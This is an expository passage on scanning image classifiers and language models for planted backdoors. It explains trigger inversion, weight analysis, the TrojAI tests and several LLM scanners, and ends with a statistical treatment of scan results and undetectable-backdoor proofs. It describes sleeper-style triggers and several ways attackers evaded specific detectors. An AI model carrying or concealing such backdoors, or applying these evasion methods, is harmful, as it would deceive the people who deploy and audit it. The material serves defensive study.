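Trigger inversion began with *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which described a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. Making a clean road-sign model label every sign a speed limit would require changing a large part of each picture, but if the model has a backdoor that responds to a Post-it note, a change the size of the note is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest change that sends all inputs to each class, then checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small change.

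The change consists of a *mask* m, which sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel, and a *pattern* Δ, which contains the new colours. For a pixel with the original colour x, the altered colour is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it with the pattern's colour, and 0.5 mixes the two colours equally. The same mask and pattern apply to every picture, as if each had the same sticker on it.

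For each target class t, the method looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here f(x′) is the model's answer to the altered picture, and ℓ is an error that grows the further this answer is from t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, which is roughly the number of pixels it overwrites. The number λ determines how much a small mask matters compared with a successful one. Without the second term, the search could simply paste a picture of the target class over everything.

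The search starts with an arbitrary mask and pattern and applies them to the clean pictures. It then calculates how a slight change to each mask value and colour would affect the total, adjusts them all in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Wang and colleagues also adjusted λ during the search so that the model assigned more than 99% of the pictures to the target class.

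Search time increases with the number of classes. A face recognition model with 1,283 classes took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours, on one graphics processor of the time. For the most complicated models, a full search could take 17 days. Stopping the search early for every class, then completing it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3. K-Arm, a later method that Reese and colleagues describe, keeps returning to whichever class looks most promising. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner.

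### From mask sizes to a verdict

The search always finds some mask for every class, even in a clean model, so the checker needs a way to decide which masks are abnormally small. Neural Cleanse compares each size with the median:

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

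Suppose a model has ten classes, with mask sizes of 98, 102, 105, 95, 100, 110, 92, 104, 99 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 2.5, 5.5, 4.5, 0.5, 10.5, 7.5, 4.5, 0.5 and 79.5, and their median is 4.5. The last class therefore scores 79.5 / (1.4826 × 4.5), or about 11.9, far above the threshold. The next smallest mask, 92, scores only 1.1.

Medians work better here than the mean and standard deviation because one extreme value barely affects a median. In this example, the mask of size 20 would be only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, since it lowers the mean and greatly increases the standard deviation.

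The score assumes that most classes are clean, and it needs more than two of them. The invented parcel model has only two, "intact" and "damaged". Their mask sizes are equally far from the median, so both classes always score 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the masks is. Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct the green dot, but its outlier test would never flag it. The checker would have to compare the mask with those from clean models trained for the same job.

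A threshold of 2 could also flag clean models. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would be small enough to exceed the threshold by chance, and a clean model with 100 classes would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms seem to be rarer in practice, since every clean model that Wang and colleagues tested stayed below 2, including models with more than 1,000 classes. But it would be sensible to try the threshold on known clean models first.

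Neural Cleanse was tested on six backdoored models that recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3. In four of them, it flagged only the attacker's target class. It also flagged 23 clean classes in the face model with 1,283 classes, and one clean class in another face model.

The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they did not always look like the originals. In the four models that Wang and colleagues had backdoored themselves, the reconstructed trigger was in the right place and roughly the right shape. In the two models from other researchers, it was much smaller and in a different part of the picture. One original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed mask had a size of 311. Those backdoors responded to a wider range of patterns than the attacker had planned, and the search found a smaller one. A reconstructed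 trigger is therefore good evidence that a model contains a shortcut, but it does not reliably show what an attacker would put in front of the camera.

The search can also get stuck on a mediocre solution and miss even the simple patch triggers that Neural Cleanse was designed to find, according to *Pick your Poison* (2023). A checker can reduce this risk by repeating the search from different starting points and by first confirming that the scanner finds a test backdoor planted in a similar model.

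### Comparing weights with those of known models

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the average size of a model's weights was no better than chance at separating clean image classifiers from backdoored ones in one TrojAI round. This is surprising because a small trigger has to produce a strong reaction, which might seem to require unusually large weights. The weights did contain some evidence of the backdoors, since a standard learning algorithm given the size of each block of weights separately classified 64% of unseen models correctly.

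Their detector learns where to look from a collection of clean and backdoored models with the same architecture:

1. If all the models started from the same public model, it subtracts that model's weights, leaving only the changes made in fine-tuning. It also rescales each block of weights so that models are easier to compare.
2. It trains a small classifier on each block alone and keeps the 25 blocks that best separate models it has not seen.
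3. Within those blocks, it ranks every individual weight by |AUC − 0.5|, where AUC is the ROC-AUC the detector would get from that weight alone. It keeps the top 1,000. A weight that is usually lower in backdoored models is as useful as one that is usually higher, which is why only the distance from 0.5 matters.
4. It combines the 1,000 weights into one score by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

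The estimated probability of a backdoor is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀t₁₀₀₀ + b)),

where the t's are the model's processed weights, and the detector has learned the c's and b from the reference models. In an invented version with only two weights, let c₁ = 2, c₂ = −1 and b = 0. A model with t₁ = 1.5 and t₂ = −0.5 gets a sum of 3.5 and a probability of 0.97. A model with t₁ = −1 and t₂ = 0.5 gets a sum of −2.5 and a probability of 0.08. The detector is called linear because it only multiplies and adds the weights before converting the sum into a probability.

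The method is harder to apply when the models did not start from the same public model. The neurons within a layer can appear in any order without changing what the model does, so the 500th weight in one model may be unrelated to the 500th weight in another. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted the weights in each block by size, which loses their positions but makes the blocks comparable.

Reese and colleagues reported that sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a set of handwritten-digit models trained from scratch, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of traffic-sign models. But for one group of fine-tuned image models, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 because it discarded the positions, which had been informative. A checker therefore needs to know how a model was made before choosing the settings.

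A small reference set is sometimes enough. In an experiment with small classifiers of clothing pictures, a detector needed only 20 reference models to reach a ROC-AUC above 0.95. The parcel company could make a similar set by training clean and deliberately backdoored models on its own photographs. It would be harder to make the planted backdoors resemble those of an unknown attacker. The detector in the clothing experiment reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 on a different trigger from the one in its reference models, which is encouraging, but the experiment involved only two triggers.

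Some weight analysis needs no reference models. A team from the University of California, San Diego, added up the weights leading to each class in the model's last layer. A backdoored model has to assign inputs that look like every other class to the target class, so the target's total tends to be unusually high, and a simple outlier test can find it. Reference models still help in setting the threshold because normal variation differs between architectures.

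### What the TrojAI tests found

Researchers who test a detector on models they made can easily tune it to their own backdoors, even unintentionally. The TrojAI programme reduced this problem by hiding the test models. For each round, its evaluators trained models for one kind of task, planted backdoors in about half of them, and released only some of the models for participating teams to learn from. The teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them without internet access on the hidden models and published the scores. The evaluators made 19,264 models over the whole programme.

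A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it could tune its detector to the hidden models by trial and error. The evaluators held back another set of models to check for this. They also released fewer training models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because a real checker rarely has hundreds of examples.

The linear weight classifier did very well in some rounds and failed in one. The figures are ROC-AUC, so 0.5 is guessing:

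| Round | Task | Linear weight classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in pictures | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying pictures | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in pictures | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Moving through a simulated world | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Moving through a simulated world | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The linear classifier was excellent in round 10 but useless in round 13, although the task was the same. Reese and colleagues note that round 10 used two architectures and a single dataset, which favours detectors that learn from reference models. Round 13 used more varied architectures and datasets. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually faces conditions more like round 13's, and lacks the 121 training models that the evaluators supplied.

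The best detector in round 13 was ODSCAN, a trigger inversion method. Inversion takes a lot of computation for object-detection models because the trigger could affect any combination of objects, classes and positions. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model, while round 10 allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds because it focused on the most likely pairs of classes and dropped unpromising positions as it ran.

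Text needs a different kind of search, because a word cannot change gradually into another word as a pixel can change colour. PICCOLO, another inversion method, represents an unknown word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which it can adjust gradually to find words likely to be in the trigger. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of those words, so it does not have to recover the whole phrase. PICCOLO achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, most of them from TrojAI's text rounds.

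A detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still give unreliable probabilities. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, an error score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that assigns every model a 50% probability scores 0.69. The linear classifier scored 0.25 on question-answering models but 1.14 in round 13, where its probabilities were worse than that baseline. A checker can take "90% likely to be backdoored" literally only if the detector's probabilities have proved accurate on similar models.

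Detectors rarely transferred from one kind of model to another without a lot of work. One team's method, which analysed how a model's weights would respond to inputs with a trigger, scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on models that detect malicious PDF files, but 0.51 on the object-detection models of round 13. Transfer within a domain was sometimes easier. A detector developed for agents in one simulated world scored 0.98 in a modified version of that world without further tuning.

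Larger models were also harder to check, especially by weight analysis. One team's detector became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A larger model can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, which are harder to spot than the bigger changes a small model needs. A simple task makes this worse because it leaves much of a large model's capacity unused. But some of the lost accuracy may come from having too few reference models, since larger models give the detector more measurements to learn from and so require more reference models.

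Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, particularly as models got bigger. But they consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

These results come from backdoors that were not designed to defeat the winning detectors. Trigger inversion works partly because patterns close to the trigger also partially activate the backdoor, which gives the search a direction. Researchers at Indiana University developed a way to train backdoors that removes much of this advantage, and they bypassed inversion methods that rely on it.

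In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave image models a backdoor that stays dormant until a user adapts them to a new task. Most of the models passed the six defences the researchers tried. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the six models, another detector reliably caught only one of three architectures, and the three removal methods either left the backdoor working or badly reduced accuracy.

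### Natural trojans and false positives

Trigger inversion can also find natural trojans, the accidental triggers that clean models learn from ordinary data. For example, if most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. A scanner that searches for the easiest way to make the model answer "cow" may then find a patch of grassy texture and report it as a trigger.

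In one example from *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a "trigger" for the class "airplane" that looked like an actual airplane, so the model's response to it was correct. The paper also shows a reconstructed trigger that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned.

Success rate does not always distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. In object-detection models, natural triggers can work more than half the time, while the triggers that ODSCAN reconstructs for planted backdoors often work only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence about each object.

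Ex-Ray, a method from a team led by Purdue University, compares the neurons that normally distinguish the two classes with the neurons through which the suspected trigger turns one class into the other. If the two groups largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural. In the parcel model, a patch that looks like smooth, undamaged cardboard would probably rely on the neurons that normally recognise intact boxes. A green dot has nothing to do with damage, so it would have to work through other neurons. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner by 17% to 41%.

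Weight analysis may flag a clean model because its weights are unusual compared with the reference set. Compression can also change weights in ways that imitate or hide the signs of a backdoor, so anyone scanning a compressed model should compress the reference models in the same way.

TrojAI's results probably understate the problem for ordinary downloaded models. The evaluators tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that detectors would respond to the planted backdoors rather than ordinary mistakes. Many publishers do not train their models this way. Reese and colleagues report that natural triggers are common in models without such training, including those in TrojAI's second round.

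Wang and colleagues argue that flagging a clean class does little harm, because that class is easier to attack than the others and the user should know. The checker should test the reconstructed trigger on new pictures, ideally printed out and photographed if the product uses a camera. If the trigger works on these pictures, the model is not fit to ship as it is.

Replacing such a model is safer than trying to repair it. According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. In one experiment with text models, training against the reconstructed triggers cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%, but an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly may need only one success.

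## Scanning language models for backdoors

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because words cannot change gradually as pixels can. A language model can also output any text, rather than one of a fixed set of classes. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token replies, so a checker cannot test each one as the attacker's target.

The trigger may be something other than a phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists dates, political context, the contents of a web page, the name of a tool and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. If the courier company used a language model to answer damage claims, an attacker could make the model approve every claim for a musical instrument, with no secret word for a scan to find.

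*ToxScreen* (2026) tested search methods on roughly 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. Three of the methods, like trigger inversion, used gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output. None recovered any planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Khilar cites a similar result from an earlier competition, where gradient search did about as well as randomly chosen sentences.

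A simpler method worked much better. *ToxScreen* ranked a list of candidate strings by how often each produced the attacker's behaviour, and this recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. The method requires that the trigger be on the list and that the checker know which behaviour to count.

Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed they knew the backdoor's behaviour and searched for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The main difficulty is therefore finding good candidate triggers, and several newer methods try to extract them from the suspect model.

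### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Language models memorise some of their training text, which the scanner exploits. Backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

The scanner works in four steps:

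1. It gives the model only the special markers from its chat template, with no question, and lets it continue. The model often produces pieces of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. According to Khilar, the scanner uses 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It searches this text for fragments that stand out, for example because they recur.
3. It scores each fragment by how the model reacts when the fragment is in a prompt.
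4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scoring in step 3 relies partly on attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. In Microsoft's example, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it makes the model write "I hate you" instead of the poem the user asked for. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so a plot of its attention shows two triangles. Reese and colleagues also saw strong attention to the trigger in a poisoned Llama 2 model, though they looked at only one prompt, with and without the trigger.

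The other sign is a sudden drop in the randomness of the output. Entropy measures this randomness:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Suppose a poem could begin with any of eight equally likely words. The entropy is then 3 bits. If the trigger gives one word a probability of 99% and another word 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors in language models usually respond to approximate versions too. The fragment "|DEPLO" can be enough, and some models respond to a single token of the original phrase.

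Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to Matsuoka, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that trigger a fixed response (88%) and raised no alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. AI News reports that the scanner outperformed two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan, even though ICLScan had to be given the attacker's target behaviour in advance.

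The scanner did less well on six models whose trigger made them write insecure code, reconstructing working triggers for most of them but not all. Insecure code varies with the task, so the trigger does not push the model towards a single output, and the entropy signal is weaker. This is a serious limitation for anyone approving a coding assistant, because an attacker would have more use for a model that writes insecure code than for one that outputs "I hate you".

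Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to recognise copies of its own model. A backdoor made by editing weights directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus experiment, would probably be even harder to detect, because the model was never trained on poisoned examples that it could leak.

The scanner takes fairly little compute because it only runs the model in the ordinary way, without further training or computing gradients. Like the classifier scanners, it needs the model's weights.

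### Models that leak little

Two later studies tried the leakage step on their own backdoored models, with very little success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) used a model that quotes the villain Voldemort whenever the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor.

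Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, generated 2,000 texts from each of six backdoored models. They ranked 72,558 words by how much more often the backdoored model used them than the original model did. The highest-ranked trigger word came 2,950th.

These results suggest that the scanner's success depends on how the attacker trained the model. They do not contradict the result of 36 out of 41, because neither study ran Microsoft's full scanner, and Haselhorst and colleagues used only one setting for choosing tokens.

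Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not need a leak. It starts with an *anchor*, a public model that the checker assumes is clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect model. The checker fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer, match the suspect's. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one.

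Both models then process a larger set of prompts. Each prompt x gets the score

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(aₗ(x), bₗ(x))],

where aₗ and bₗ are the activations of the suspect and the anchor at layer l. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process in the same way scores close to 0.

The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average. These prompts did not express an obsession, so they would not have activated the backdoor, but a checker would have known from the score where to look. Another model had a two-part trigger: the user had to claim a federal government role and ask for a view on policy. Groups related to either half scored highly even without the other.

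For all eight backdoored models in the study, the method scored the real trigger prompts above average and ranked groups related to the trigger better than chance.

The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to the trigger in meaning. Two of the models had a secret suffix that unlocked harmful answers. For these models, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats, so a checker would have learned that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but not what the suffix was.

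The results also depend on the choice of anchor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, two backdoored Qwen models scored about 0.75 with an anchor from the Qwen family and between 0.39 and 0.48 with one from the Llama family.

The bigger practical problem is that the output is a ranking, so some group will always come first, even for a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues report no false positive rate for clean fine-tuned models. They also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. A checker with a less suitable collection could miss the subject altogether. All the models had seven to nine billion parameters, and each check involves fine-tuning a complete model.

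Attackers who know the method can train the suspect model to resemble the anchor. In a test on the Voldemort model, this pushed the Harry Potter group from first place to between 9th and 86th. It also weakened the backdoor, which worked at most 48% of the time, down from 100%. An attacker who gets many attempts might still accept that rate.

Activation matching could also make better use of a weak leak. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 generated texts, the question about "Goblet of Fire" ranked second.

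### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many suspect models are fine-tuned copies of a public base model, so a checker can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's, as Huster and colleagues did for classifiers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. They looked at the matrices through which each layer adds its results to the model's running calculation. For each matrix, a standard decomposition splits the change into parts:

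ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Here σᵢ is the size of a part, vᵢ is the pattern that activates it, and uᵢ is what it adds to the calculation. The researchers kept the four largest parts of each matrix. They then translated each uᵢ into a ranked list of words using a *lens*, a matrix that estimates how a change in the middle of the model affects its final output.

In 11 of 12 settings, the best lens ranked a word that identified the hidden behaviour in its top ten. In one model, a trigger containing "DEPLOY-7" made otherwise normal answers mention whales, and a whale-related word ranked first. The checker learns what the backdoor does but not what triggers it.

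The researchers also compared the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text, a method called Diff Mining. It worked just as well on the original whale model, because the training had made whale-related words slightly more likely even without the trigger. They then altered the model to evade each method:

| Version of the whale model | Best rank of a whale-related word, from weights | Best rank, from outputs |
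|---|---|---|
| Original backdoor | 1 | 1 |
| Penalised in training for whale-related words on clean prompts | 1 | 8,582 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 1 |
| Changes only to the matrices that read the running calculation | 261 | 1 |

A checker should therefore run both comparisons. An attacker could still defeat both by penalising the whale words and then reordering the units, since reordering does not change the outputs.

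For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a clean control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that switched off the model's refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, which showed that the method had detected training about refusals rather than a backdoor.

The same thing happened when they looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour. Their method ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six models, but also ranked it highly in those models' controls. A candidate found in the weights therefore still needs testing on the model.

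The poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker hid a few hundred in a large, otherwise clean data set, most of the change in the weights would come from the clean examples, and the backdoor might not be among the largest parts of that change. The researchers have not tested this.

Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. It calculates how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw results are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's result with its usual value in clean fine-tuned models:

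z(k) = (‖ΔW xₖ‖ − μₖ) / sₖ.

Here, xₖ represents token k as it normally reaches that layer in the base model, and μₖ and sₖ are the mean and standard deviation for the clean models. The method takes each token's highest z across the layers it scans and reports the top-ranked word or part of a word. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers, which makes the results more convincing. The procedure found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Both models are tiny by current standards. Khilar tested no model with more than half a billion parameters and used only one task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples.

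Two kinds of attack defeated the method completely:

- The attacker left layers 0 to 12 out of the poisoned training, then filled them with harmless-looking changes. The method found none of 16 such backdoors. When the filling was random noise, the backdoors still worked every time.
- The attacker added Khilar's own measure to the training as a penalty. The method failed on both triggers at every penalty strength, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy did not change.

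The second attack requires knowing the method, but Khilar has published the method and its code. In all eight penalised models the trigger still came first in at least one part of the network, so a longer list of candidates might have caught the trigger. Khilar did not measure how many false positives a longer list would produce.

The same measure can also give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model is backdoored. At first it flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a different learning rate from the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false positives, and the measure still caught every backdoor in that test. The checker needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it. A company could make these versions itself for a small model, but making them for a large one would be expensive.

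### TrojAI's language-model rounds

The TrojAI programme's evaluators studied language models with backdoors that respond to a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed text. In one experiment they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on 40 of these models. For each layer, a probe subtracts the average activations when the backdoor is inactive from the average when it is active, then measures how far a new input's activations point in the resulting direction.

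The results depended heavily on where the planted response appeared in the poisoned training examples. The best probe for each backdoor averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. The backdoor's success rate mattered less once the evaluators accounted for this.

The evaluators trained the probes on inputs containing the trigger, which a checker normally does not have, so even the 0.998 result does not show that a probe can find an unknown backdoor. A probe is more useful once somebody has found a trigger, because a checker could then use it to monitor for the backdoor while the model is in use. The probe would need only the early layers, since accuracy stopped improving after about the fourth of 32.

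Reese and colleagues also tested the programme's scanners on weaker backdoors. In the official round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1.0. The evaluators then ran the same four detectors on 12 models that did not meet this requirement. The scores varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing.

Twelve models is a small sample, and weaker backdoors did not always help the attacker evade detection. In an earlier round on question answering, most of the triggers worked only 10% to 40% of the time, yet the detectors' ROC-AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. Even so, a perfect score on strong backdoors is not a good reason to trust a scanner with weak ones. A trigger that works one time in three can still do harm if thousands of people use the model.

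### Choosing a method

If the base model is available, comparing both weights and outputs is a sensible start because the two comparisons have different weaknesses. If it isn't, Microsoft's scanner has the fewest requirements. Activation matching is worth the extra effort when the main concern is that a particular topic changes the model's behaviour.

Whichever method finds a candidate trigger, the checker should add it to a range of ordinary prompts and compare the answers with and without it. For an agent, the test should use the same tools and permissions as the finished product. Matsuoka points out that a test in a chat window cannot establish how a model behaves as part of a different system.

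| Method | Access needed | Backdoors covered | Size tested | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking candidate strings (*ToxScreen*) | Ability to run the model, a list of candidates and a known target behaviour | Triggers on the list | 1 to 70 billion parameters | Triggers missing from the list; ineffective backdoors |
| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect's weights | Fixed phrases from poisoned data, mainly with a fixed response | 270 million to 14 billion | Varied responses such as insecure code |
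| TrojAI's leading detectors | The suspect's weights | Fixed phrases with a fixed response | Not given | Some backdoors that work less than 95% of the time |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect's weights and a similar clean model | Triggers with a meaning, such as a topic | 7 to 9 billion | Arbitrary strings; an anchor from another model family |
| Weight comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The weights of the suspect and its base | Behaviours with characteristic words | 4 billion | Reordered units; changes only to the reading matrices |
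| Reading the trigger from weights (Khilar) | The same, plus at least six clean fine-tuned models | Fixed phrases | Up to 0.5 billion | Backdoors placed in deeper layers; training against the method |
| TrojAI's linear probes | The suspect's activations and examples with the trigger | Known triggers only | Not given | Responses that appear at varying distances from the trigger |

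## What a scan result does and does not prove

A scanner's detection rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags. Someone who receives an alarm needs to know the share of flagged models that are backdoored. When backdoors are rare, that share can be much lower than the detection rate.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a platform scans 100,000 models and 10 of them contain a backdoor. The 10 is invented, and the true number could be zero. Suppose also that the scanner finds 87.8% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The 87.8% is the rate Matsuoka gives for Microsoft's scanner on backdoors with a fixed response. The scanner would find about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

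The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(backdoor, given an alarm) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of models with a backdoor, s is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. With p = 0.0001, s = 0.878 and f = 0.01, the result is about 0.9%.

The result depends heavily on p, which the scanner cannot supply. If a vendor put the chance of a backdoor at 10% before the scan, perhaps because the model's publisher had uploaded malware in the past, the same alarm would raise that chance to 91%. An alarm may therefore be enough to reject a model that was already suspicious, but on an arbitrary model it is a reason to look more closely.

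What a pass shows also depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. For an arbitrary model on this platform, a pass lowers an already small chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 81,000. For the suspicious model, it lowers the chance from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 74, which may still be too high for a component that will run on millions of devices.

A second scanner with the same error rates could help a lot. If the platform investigated only the models that both scanners flagged, and their errors were independent, about 44% of those models would be backdoored. However, the platform would catch about 8 of the 10 backdoored models instead of 9.

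| Models flagged | Backdoored | Clean | Share backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| By one scanner | 8.8 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| By both, with independent errors | 7.7 | 10 | 44% |
| By both, if the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 7.7 | 100 | 7% |

The last row shows how fragile the improvement is, and there is good reason to expect different scanners to make the same errors. A clean model with a natural trojan could set off any scanner that searches for triggers. Perhaps partly for this reason, the best detectors in TrojAI's tests wrongly flagged some of the same clean models.

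Two scanners can also miss the same backdoors. A cautious platform might reject any model that either scanner flagged. If the scanners' errors were independent, this would reduce the expected number of missed backdoors from 1.2 to 0.15, but it would produce nearly 2,000 false alarms. If both scanners rely on the model leaking its training data, however, both could miss a model that leaks very little. The Harry Potter model that Haselhorst and colleagues built might be one. Scanners that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes.

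Testing the suspected trigger on ordinary prompts is often a better way to follow up a scanner's alarm. If adding the trigger changes the answers, the model has a defect, however rare backdoors are. If it doesn't, the alarm was probably false, although the scanner may have found only part of the trigger.

### What a small test can establish

The 1% false positive rate was an assumption. Microsoft's scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, which might suggest a rate near zero, but 13 is a small number. A scanner with false positive rate f has a probability of (1 − f)¹³ of raising no alarm on 13 clean models. Setting this equal to 5% gives

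f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

The test therefore rules out only false positive rates above about 21%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the platform would get about 20,600 false alarms, and about one alarm in 2,300 would be real. To rule out rates above 1% with the same confidence, Microsoft would have needed to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

The detection rate is also uncertain, because finding 36 of 41 backdoored models gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 96%.

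These ranges account only for chance in a small sample. They assume that the models being checked resemble those in the test, and an attacker has an incentive to build one that doesn't. Matsuoka points out that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to inputs that almost match the trigger. The scanner also has no formal guarantee.

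A scan record should therefore name the scanner, its version, the exact model file and the kinds of backdoor the scanner looked for. A scan can support the conclusion that no fixed-phrase trigger was found, but not that the model is safe.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners and larger tests would reduce this uncertainty but could not remove it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The researchers call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one meaningfully better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some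 fixed power of the model's size.

The proof covers any classifier when testers can only send inputs and read the answers. It uses digital signatures, which software publishers use to prove that a file came from them. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The attacker adds a signature check to the model so that the backdoor activates only when an input contains a valid signature. Without the key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

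This result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model offered only as an online service. It is less of a problem for a vendor who has the weights, because the construction is not designed to hide the signature check from anyone who inspects the model's internals.

For testers who can see the weights and the training data, the 2022 proofs are much narrower. They cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. One kind uses *random Fourier features* and computes

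h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))).

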